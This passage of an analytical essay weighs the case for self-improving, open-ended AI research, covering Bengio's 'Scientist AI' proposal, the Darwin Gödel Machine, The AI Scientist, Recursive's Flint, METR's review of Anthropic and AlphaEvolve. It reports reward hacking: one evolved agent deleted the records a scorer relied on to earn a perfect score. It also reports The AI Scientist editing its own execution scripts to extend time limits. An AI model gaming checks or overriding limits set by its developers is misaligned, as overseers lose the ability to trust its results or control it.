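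Javorsky says that nothing comparable exists for cancer, and that medicine needs better data more than it needs intelligence. There are already more trained scientists than laboratories can support. By some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days now, yet the number of new treatments reaching patients has stayed roughly flat. Clinical trials also take years, no matter how intelligent the drug's designer is. Javorsky would put more money into specialised tools and long-running studies like the UK Biobank, which follows 500,000 people. She would also change the incentives that lead companies to abandon promising antibiotics that aren't profitable enough.

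She also thinks the race to superintelligence takes money away from this work. She compares more than $540 billion of spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the $7.2 billion annual budget of the US National Cancer Institute. The comparison is loose because much of the infrastructure also serves paying customers, and investors who gave up on data centres would not necessarily fund cancer research. It is also not specific to open-ended research. The $650 million that Recursive raised is about 9% of the institute's annual budget.

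Advocates could answer that more medical papers do not amount to more intelligence, and that a much better scientist might learn more from each patient or choose better drugs to test. AlphaFold partly supports this answer, because the protein database existed for decades before anyone built a program that could use it so well. Its developer, DeepMind, was also trying to create general AI. Javorsky herself accepts that AI could greatly speed up mathematics and physics, where the basic rules are known. Her doubts are about biology, which she says has no such rules.

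Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a more general substitute. The leading AI companies are building agents, which make plans and pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues would instead build a "Scientist AI", designed to understand the world without acting in it or pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Researchers could ask it how likely a drug is to shrink a certain kind of tumour, or use its predictions to choose their next experiment.

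Keeping it this way would take care, because a prediction can affect the world. A forecast about an election might change how people vote. The proposed solution is to have the system make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. Its training would also have a single best solution that doesn't depend on what happens in the real world. With more computing power, the system should come closer to that solution and so become more accurate and safer. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which AI systems became more prone to deception with more training.

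A Scientist AI could also check the actions that ordinary agents propose and block any that seem too likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest using one to help build superintelligence more safely. They base their case on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should proceed carefully when a possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. They cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence above 10%.

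Scientist AI has far less funding than self-improving AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to develop the idea. Recursive raised about sixteen times as much. By July 2026, LawZero had a formal safety case for the design, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument that a system will be safe, so it can't show that a Scientist AI would discover as much as an agent would.

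Advocates can reasonably reply that a Scientist AI could slow research down, because people would still have to decide what to do with its answers. Rocktäschel wants to automate science so that people are not the slowest part of the process. Hughes and colleagues' claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended is a weaker argument against a Scientist AI, which is meant to propose hypotheses and experiments and would also count as open-ended if it kept producing new theories that people could learn from. Advocates and critics mainly disagree about whether an AI should choose and carry out its own actions, including changes to itself.

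Neither Javorsky nor Bengio offers another way to get the benefits specific to this route. A program that reads mammograms can't show how intelligence evolves from simple beginnings, though Clune no longer bases his case on that promise.

### Better sooner or better later?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Clune's 2026 essay leaves open whether powerful AI is better sooner or later. His objection applies even if the benefits are real. Clune prefers a world with superintelligence to one without it, but someone deciding whether to speed up the research is choosing between, for example, superintelligence in 2030 and superintelligence in 2040. People could get the cures either way, but they would get them ten years sooner with the earlier date and have ten more years to work on safety with the later one.

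Clune touched on this in 2019, when his case for investing in AI-GAs depended on the benefits of getting general AI sooner outweighing the risks. The 2026 essay says the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks but doesn't discuss how a delay would change either.

The best reply is that people are dying now. Cancer alone kills almost 10 million a year, and if superintelligence would cure it, each year of delay could mean millions of preventable deaths. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who rejects this argument, says that supporters of faster AI speak of an "invisible graveyard". The number of lives that faster development would save depends on how soon cures would follow superintelligence, which Javorsky disputes. Advocates would also have to weigh those lives against any reduction in the risk of catastrophe from a delay.

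Clune replies that self-improving AI is inevitable, so the best he can do is help make it safe. But even if it is inevitable, it could still be better for it to arrive later, so inevitability would settle the matter only if nobody could affect the timing. The heads of several AI companies evidently think someone can, because in September 2026 they joined a call to slow the technology down, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report.

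Clune could say, perhaps correctly, that one small company hardly changes when superintelligence arrives. But a company that small may also have little effect on how safe superintelligence is. To justify joining in, he needs some reason to expect the company to affect safety more than speed, such as safety tools that other companies would adopt.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) distrusts this kind of reasoning because he once used it himself. For years, he writes, he told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. He now thinks he believed this because he wanted to continue work he loved. His experience shows how easily a well-informed researcher can misjudge the risks of his own work, though it doesn't show that Clune is making the same mistake. Clune says he has worried about the question for over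 a decade and has lost sleep over it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, objects most strongly to taking people out of AI research. He told the Associated Press that fully autonomous self-improvement was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He explained that AI works much faster than people do, so progress speeds up as it takes over more of the research. Aguirre and Javorsky both work for the institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so their claims warrant the same caution as a founder's.

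John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the same reporters that developers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have AI improve AI by itself have brought small gains and no big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks companies are now much closer to those leaps. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* covers a similar disagreement. Greenblatt thinks human-level AI systems might build runaway superintelligence by 2032, but Patel has long doubted it because he expects shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow the process.

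If Patel is right, people will have more time to notice and correct problems, but the cures and abundance will also take longer to arrive. Advocates can't easily promise an explosion of discovery and also reassure critics that self-improvement will be gradual.

### The factual questions in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to everyone's future is acceptable for the sake of people who are ill now. Much of it, however, depends on questions that evidence could help to answer:

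- **How far can people steer an open-ended search?** Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman suggested running a search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies end up with similar results, the process is more predictable than critics fear. Nature gives mixed evidence, since evolution has arrived at similar solutions several times, but interventions in ecosystems often have unexpected effects.
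- **Can safety checks keep up with a system that changes itself?** Sheth and colleagues doubt that existing methods can. Clune expects open-ended methods to help with the checking.
- **Is medicine short of intelligence?** Javorsky thinks that data, time and incentives matter more, which would make superintelligence much less useful against disease than Clune hopes.
- **Can AI make major discoveries without pursuing goals?** If a Scientist AI worked as well as an agent, faster science would no longer be a good reason to accept the risks of agents.
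- **How quickly would self-improvement speed up?** Greenblatt and Aguirre think it could run away, while Patel and Thickstun are more doubtful.
- **If Recursive stopped, would someone else build the same thing just as soon?** Clune's argument from inevitability needs the answer to be close to yes.
- **Would a delay make superintelligence safer?** It would if researchers used the time to solve safety problems, but perhaps not if less careful developers used it to catch up.

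## Does AI that improves AI deliver?

Advocates expect automation to start with AI research and spread from there, so AI research is the first place to look for results. Clune worked on two of the main systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and The AI Scientist, and his company Recursive built a third, the Eureka Machine. All three do useful work, but it is harder to tell how much of it depends on open-ended search, because a stronger language model would help any such system.

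### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead makes a change and then tests whether the new version does better.

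It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that gives the model two tools. One tool runs commands and the other views and overwrites files. The agent can rewrite the program, but the language model never changes. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
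3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The archive would be of little use if the system always picked the best agent in it. Instead, the chance of picking an agent is proportional to

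$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working offspring its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. Weak agents therefore keep getting a chance to lead somewhere.

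After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real problems in open-source Python projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the inventions were simple. The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, while a later one could replace a single passage. Other agents made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. On SWE-bench, the final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the test's organisers had reproduced, but scored below the best commercial ones.

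### What the archive added

Zhang and colleagues also ran three weakened versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive the system made almost no progress, but that is a weak baseline because it has to continue from its latest agent even when the last change made things worse. A fairer baseline goes back to the best agent so far, as a sensible engineer would, and the full system beat it by about 10 percentage points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. This may be because two ancestors of the full system's best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that always built on the best agent so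 far would probably have abandoned that line.

Self-modification also helped. When the original agent wrote every change, progress slowed early and stopped about 10 points short of the full system on both tests. But this version still achieved well over half of the full system's gain on each test, so most of the improvement didn't require an agent that gets better at improving itself.

These differences rest on few measurements. The 8-point gap on Polyglot amounts to four tasks out of fifty. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on that test and it averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeat runs for the weakened versions. The budgets also differed. One full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without an archive and the version without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. More money might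 not have helped the weaker versions much, since both had stalled, but equal budgets would have made a better comparison.

The search also chose its best agent using the same tasks that produced its score, which favours agents that were lucky on those tasks. On Polyglot, the winner scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full test, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Much of the gain was still real, as the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, even though its search had not used Polyglot. The agent that evolved on Polyglot carried over less well, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench against the starting agent's 20%.

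In another experiment, the system cheated. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that in long sessions the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up test results instead of running the tests. They asked the system to fix this and scored each agent from 0 to 2. One agent reached 1.67 through legitimate repairs. Another disobeyed its instructions and removed the records that the scoring program relied on. It scored a perfect 2 after two changes, although the language model was still making up results. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents. Cheating was more common when they left it visible.

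The researchers discovered the trick by looking at what the agent had changed. That would be much harder with thousands of agents, or in research with no reliable way to tell real improvements from false ones.

### Systems that change more of themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. Zhang and colleagues fixed these rules to save computation, because testing a change to the search could require running many searches. They also left out retraining the language model, so the model's abilities still limit how much the machine can improve.

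Some other systems loosen the first restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and an earlier system called Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have improved in more than one field. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the success of all its descendants. This makes sense if an agent that is mediocre at programming can sometimes produce good descendants.

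The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves the evaluators together with the agents. A fixed test stops being useful once every agent passes it, so harder evaluators could keep the search going. But the evaluators could also come to reward things people don't want, and the agents would evolve to match. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reports that the researchers consider the work preliminary and want longer runs to see how far it can scale.

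### The AI Scientist

The Darwin Gödel Machine optimizes a score that people have chosen. The AI Scientist is designed to automate more of a researcher's job, including choosing the question. In the 2024 version, people supplied a small working program, such as one that trains a simple language model. The system proposed ideas for changing it, edited the code, ran experiments, plotted the results and wrote a paper with a literature review. An automated reviewer then assessed the paper using a machine learning conference's guidelines. The paper that introduced the system, *The AI Scientist* (2024), reported a cost of about $15 per manuscript.

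The version published in *Nature* can also write its own starting program. It then searches through a tree of experiments, trying several variants and continuing from the promising ones. After each experiment, the system records notes to use in the next.

Its best-known success came in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. With the organisers' permission, the researchers submitted three papers written entirely by the system. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so one success in three is no better than the typical rate, though three papers are too few to judge by. People had also chosen the three from a larger batch. The researchers thought none of them met the main conference's standard.

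The most detailed outside evaluation of the 2024 version is *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), by Joeran Beel and two colleagues. It found that coding errors caused 42% of the system's experiments to fail. The system also labelled well-known techniques as new, and some of its papers contained invented numbers. Beel's team compared the quality to that of a rushed undergraduate paper, but was impressed that the system could produce a paper for $6 to $15 and about three and a half hours of human work. The later version fixed some of these weaknesses, and today's language models are much stronger than the ones Beel's team tested. But a low cost per paper doesn't mean that useful discoveries are cheap, and large numbers of weak papers would burden reviewers.

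The AI Scientist also worked around a restriction set by its developers. When some of its experiments ran over their time limits, the system edited the scripts that controlled its own execution, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports. In some cases it tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

The larger gap in this evidence for self-improving AI is that the papers The AI Scientist writes don't make it any better at research. A finding about neural networks helps the system only if someone uses it to build the next version. *AI Finds A Way* also suggests that the pipeline could in future support an archive of knowledge that grows as human science does. A convincing result from Sakana AI's self-improvement laboratory would be a system whose own discoveries measurably speed up its later research.

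### The Eureka Machine and Flint

Recursive says it has begun building such a system. In June 2026 the company released the first results from what Socher calls the Eureka Machine. The program proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and decides what to try next. It pursues many lines of research at once and builds on the useful ones.

Recursive reported record results on three tests: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small one as fast as possible, and speeding up the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. According to Loop Daily (2026), Socher said that the system, not the team, had invented the code and the ideas behind it, and that Recursive was publishing the discoveries so others could check them. Each test has a clear target and can be scored quickly, which suits automated search. In a talk, Socher distinguished short optimisation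 runs on such tests from research systems that truly improve themselves.

Flint, released on October 21, was a more practical trial. It is a language model for writing code on a laptop, with 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Only 2.5 billion of them are active for each token, or chunk of text, which makes the model fast. Recursive says in *Introducing Flint* that a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months, and that the Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part.

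The company gives the most detail about speed. The machine started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, tried other arrangements, and found the one Recursive used. After training, it looked for ways to store the model's numbers in fewer bits. It compressed the output layer to 4 bits, against common practice, then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. This took almost half as many training steps as Recursive's usual method, and the compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the original across the company's tests.

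The machine also wrote specialised code for Apple and Nvidia chips. In similar earlier work, evolved code from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up part of the training of the company's Gemini models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, Nvidia said the new code made Flint 55% faster on one of its machines without changing the model. Nvidia sells those machines and has invested in Recursive, but others can check the speed.

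In Recursive's own tests, Flint outperformed other models of the same design with fewer than 50 billion parameters on several coding benchmarks. The company ran each test at least five times and, on a test that allowed internet access, counted any solution the model had looked up as a failure. Anyone can download Flint and repeat the tests. Recursive reports that Flint generates more than 125 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro, up to twice the speed of comparable models. Flint is strong for a small model, but the company warns that it may need more guidance than the larger commercial models, so it is not an advance on the best AI.

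The tests measure the finished model, not how much people or the Eureka Machine contributed to its quality. People chose to build a fast coding model for laptops and worked alongside the machine throughout, but Recursive doesn't break down who did what. It also doesn't report how much computing the project used or how the same team would have done with ordinary coding agents. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much time the machine saved, even if four months sounds quick.

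Flint also comes from only one pass through the loop. Recursive, which calls Flint its starting point, wants a research process that improves with each model. To show recursive improvement, the company would have to use what it gained from Flint to improve the Eureka Machine, then show that the improved machine achieved more with the next model.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has achieved more with AI-assisted research than any of these projects. Its large research teams increasingly use Claude to help develop its successors. From August to October 2026, the company gave staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, an unusually close look at the results, letting them examine internal data and interview about 15 employees.

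Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used an index that combines many benchmarks. The index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast if the trend includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

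METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work might be slower.

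Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment, but it depends on AI companies for access.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic wasn't simply exaggerating its progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential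 RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump in ability could explain the data from the public models alone, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much clearer.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her model, AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. If $g_C$ and $g_A$ are their growth rates before the acceleration, total progress is $g_C+g_A$. To double the total while compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must improve at a new rate $g_A'$, where

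$$\frac{g_A'}{g_A}=\frac{2(g_C+g_A)-g_C}{g_A}=2+\frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

If compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as better methods did, methods must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She then assumes that better methods depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Keeping up that pace takes even more as the easy ideas run out, so she settles on about 10 times. Staff at Anthropic estimate that internal models speed them up about 12 times.

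The calculation works backwards from METR's estimate, so it can't confirm that estimate. If the true acceleration were 1.4, the researchers would need far less help. The staff figure is independent of the calculation, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

Even so, this is better evidence that AI can speed up AI research than anything from the Darwin Gödel Machine or Flint, because it concerns some of the strongest models in the world. It also somewhat supports Greenblatt's side of the dispute with Patel. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. However, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

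Anthropic's progress supports the advocates' prediction that AI would take over much of the work of designing AI. But people at Anthropic still direct the research, and METR credits AI assistance in general, not an archive or any other open-ended method. A large laboratory seems able to get much of the promised acceleration without open-ended methods, by giving good researchers better models.

### Better search or better models?

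Zhang and colleagues came closest to separating the two when they put different language models into their starting agent and their best evolved agent:

| Test | Language model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
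| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The search clearly helped on SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of the three models, did not improve the starting agent, but it did very well with the tools and methods the search found. The starting agent was deliberately basic, though, and a human engineer would probably have quickly given it a better editing tool.

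On Polyglot, by contrast, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent raised its score from 14.2% to 32%, slightly more than the whole search had achieved with o3-mini. With either Claude model, the evolved agent scored only about one percentage point higher than the original. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but such a small gain is weak support for that. The search may mostly have found ways around problems that o3-mini had and Claude didn't.

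Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models have made some of this engineering unnecessary on current coding tests. They expect other parts, such as external memory and several agents working in parallel, to remain useful on harder tasks. If they are right, search and stronger models will continue to add to each other's gains; otherwise, each new model will make some of what an expensive search has found unnecessary.

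More comparison runs could settle much of this, and some would be cheap. Testing one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks costs about $5, against $350 on SWE-bench, so testing all 80 agents from a run on Polyglot would cost about $400. Researchers could run the full system and the version that always builds on the best agent ten times each, with the same language model and budget, then test the best agent from each run on tasks the search had never used. A third set of runs could spend the same budget on repeated attempts at each task by the starting agent. If the full system still did best, its advantage would be due to the search. Repeating the experiment with each new language model would show whether that advantage grows or shrinks.

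Recursive could run a similar trial on the scale of a real project. It could give two equally skilled teams the same language models and computing budget, and ask both to build a small coding model, with only one team using the Eureka Machine. A third team could use the machine with its memory of earlier experiments switched off. To test for recursive improvement, the company could keep a copy of the machine as it was before Flint and give the old and new versions the same research problem. Both versions would need to use the same underlying language model, since the newer one might otherwise win only because another company had since released a better model.

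## Has open-ended search sped up mathematics and science?

Outside AI research, archive-based search has its best record in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer within seconds. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved on the best known answers to several problems and made the company's data centres slightly more efficient. In 2026, however, other AI systems proved much more famous theorems, and archives seem to have played little part. Advocates of archive-based search have a better argument in the kinds of research that AI still does badly.

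### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Mathematicians often look for the best possible example of something. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four links. An ordinary search program starts with a random network, adds or removes one link at a time and keeps the changes that improve the network. It easily gets stuck on a network that no single change improves.

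FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in January 2024, searches among programs that build networks instead of among the networks themselves. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, works in the same basic way:

1. A person writes a simple starting program and a checker, which runs any program it receives and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its archive and shows them to a language model.
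3. The language model writes an altered program.
4. The checker scores the new program, and AlphaEvolve stores it if it does well. Then it returns to step 2.

Searching among programs helps because many of the best mathematical objects are very regular, and regular objects can usually be generated by short programs, as the best network of 50 points can. The many mediocre networks where an ordinary search gets stuck may have no simple program.

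A language model takes much longer to write a program than a computer takes to change one link in a network, so AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that do the searching. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best network so far, and it can try millions of networks in that time. Programs that explore widely tend to score best early on, while those that make fine adjustments do better later.

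The archive also has to stay varied. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques for this. Island models evolve groups of programs separately. MAP-Elites works like the archive of walking robots, but sorts programs by features such as length and complexity.

FunSearch evolved only 10 to 20 lines of code, needed millions of attempts from a small language model, and didn't benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of attempts, and does better with stronger models.

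Hughes and colleagues count FunSearch's mathematical discoveries among the achievements of open-ended systems. But people choose the problem and write the checker that scores each program, and the search can make no further progress once no program can score higher. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use an archive, a technique from open-ended search, to pursue a fixed goal, so their results are by-products of open-ended research.

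### What AlphaEvolve found

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems in the white paper that introduced it. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The improvements were often small. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. In eleven dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

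The white paper also reports savings in computing. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also sped up an important piece of the code that trains the Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. Even 1% is worth a lot to a company of Google's size, but the overall saving is much smaller than 23% because that piece of code accounts for only a small part of the training time.

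Georgiev and colleagues, including the Fields medallist Terence Tao, then ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. The researchers think experts using conventional methods could probably have made some of the same improvements. The main advantage was scale. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most, so one team could try many.

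Some of the most interesting results came from asking AlphaEvolve for a program that worked for every size of a problem. The Kakeya problem is to find how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for one version of it, and another Google system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works. Google's AlphaProof then translated the proof into a form that a computer could check. AlphaEvolve's constructions for two related problems inspired papers by Tao.

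Preparation can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how specialists use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

It is hard to say how much AlphaEvolve's archive contributes to its results, though two findings support advocates of open-ended search. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on two problems without evolution, so that the language model always started from the same initial program, and the results were worse. Georgiev and colleagues found that adding a weaker language model sometimes helped, perhaps because its suggestions were more varied.

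*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It compares popular systems of this type with two much simpler methods. On mathematical bounds, all the methods did about equally well when they searched the same range of possible solutions. Widening that range helped every method and mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. If this holds generally, much of the credit for AlphaEvolve's results belongs to the people who set up the problems.

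The technique behind AlphaEvolve doesn't depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The proofs of 2026

AlphaEvolve is good at finding examples, but most famous open problems require a proof. In 2026 language models began producing many proofs. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, when they resolved at most four in any year.

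Progress on less famous problems had been faster, but still slow by comparison. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős marked 111 of them as solved during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or five to six a month. Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, but no one had updated the list.

The largest release came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made substantial progress on roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. A search like AlphaEvolve's might have found some of the counterexamples,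 but these made up only 21% of the results.

OpenAI probably didn't use an archive, judging by its account of its method. The company said that a single agent working from a single prompt had produced almost all of the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The agent may well have tried many approaches and gone back to earlier ones. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results. Even if it did, that is very different from evolving a large population of solutions over thousands of rounds.

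The most famous results came about in different ways. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function, which govern the spacing of the prime numbers, all lie on one line. Mathematicians already knew that these zeros lie in a strip around the line. In October, OpenAI's model produced a 199-page proof that a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this proof, which probably took far more computing. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models. djbinder credits a mathematician working with language models and doesn't mention evolutionary search.

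A start-up called PSI produced another proof, of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that PSI's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had the proof by the third day. A system that works for days probably needs to store partial results, so this one may have used something like an archive. But the new model could explain most of the system's success.

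The 2026 proofs do support the idea of stepping stones. One of OpenAI's results shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other results from the same release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found his favourite technique in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls both solutions deeply creative.

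The published literature of mathematics already serves as an archive. A model trained on that literature can combine ideas from its distant parts without a separate program to store and select them. This may be why a single agent was enough for so many problems.

### Is open-endedness essential?

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues predicted that gains from making models larger and training them on passive data, such as text from the internet, would "soon plateau". They argued that text could teach a system how to make discoveries only if it recorded how ideas developed, which people seldom write down in full. The system would therefore have to learn from experience. They expected the fastest path to superintelligence to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms for this reason.

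AI has clearly not plateaued since then, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because AI companies stopped relying on passive data alone. They now also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so their models learn from their own attempts. This change suggests that Hughes and colleagues, who had also proposed this approach, were right about the value of experience.

The record supports less well the claim that superhuman AI needs an open-ended algorithm. djbinder describes the best systems as already superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI obtained most of its results by giving a general model a question and letting it work. Hughes and colleagues were writing about AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks, and mathematics is only one field, but it is a large one and was among their own examples of where open-ended systems had made discoveries.

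They could reply that the 2026 systems are open-ended, just as AlphaGo is under their definition. OpenAI's successive models might qualify if each one proves theorems that mathematicians could not have foreseen from the previous one. But the open-ended system would then include OpenAI's staff, who decide what to train and when, and the claim would again give no particular reason to build archives.

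A better reply is that people chose the model's questions. Mathematicians had spent decades deciding which problems were worth solving, and OpenAI drew on that work. Choosing what to study is a large part of science, and current models are much worse at it.

### Research without a ready-made question

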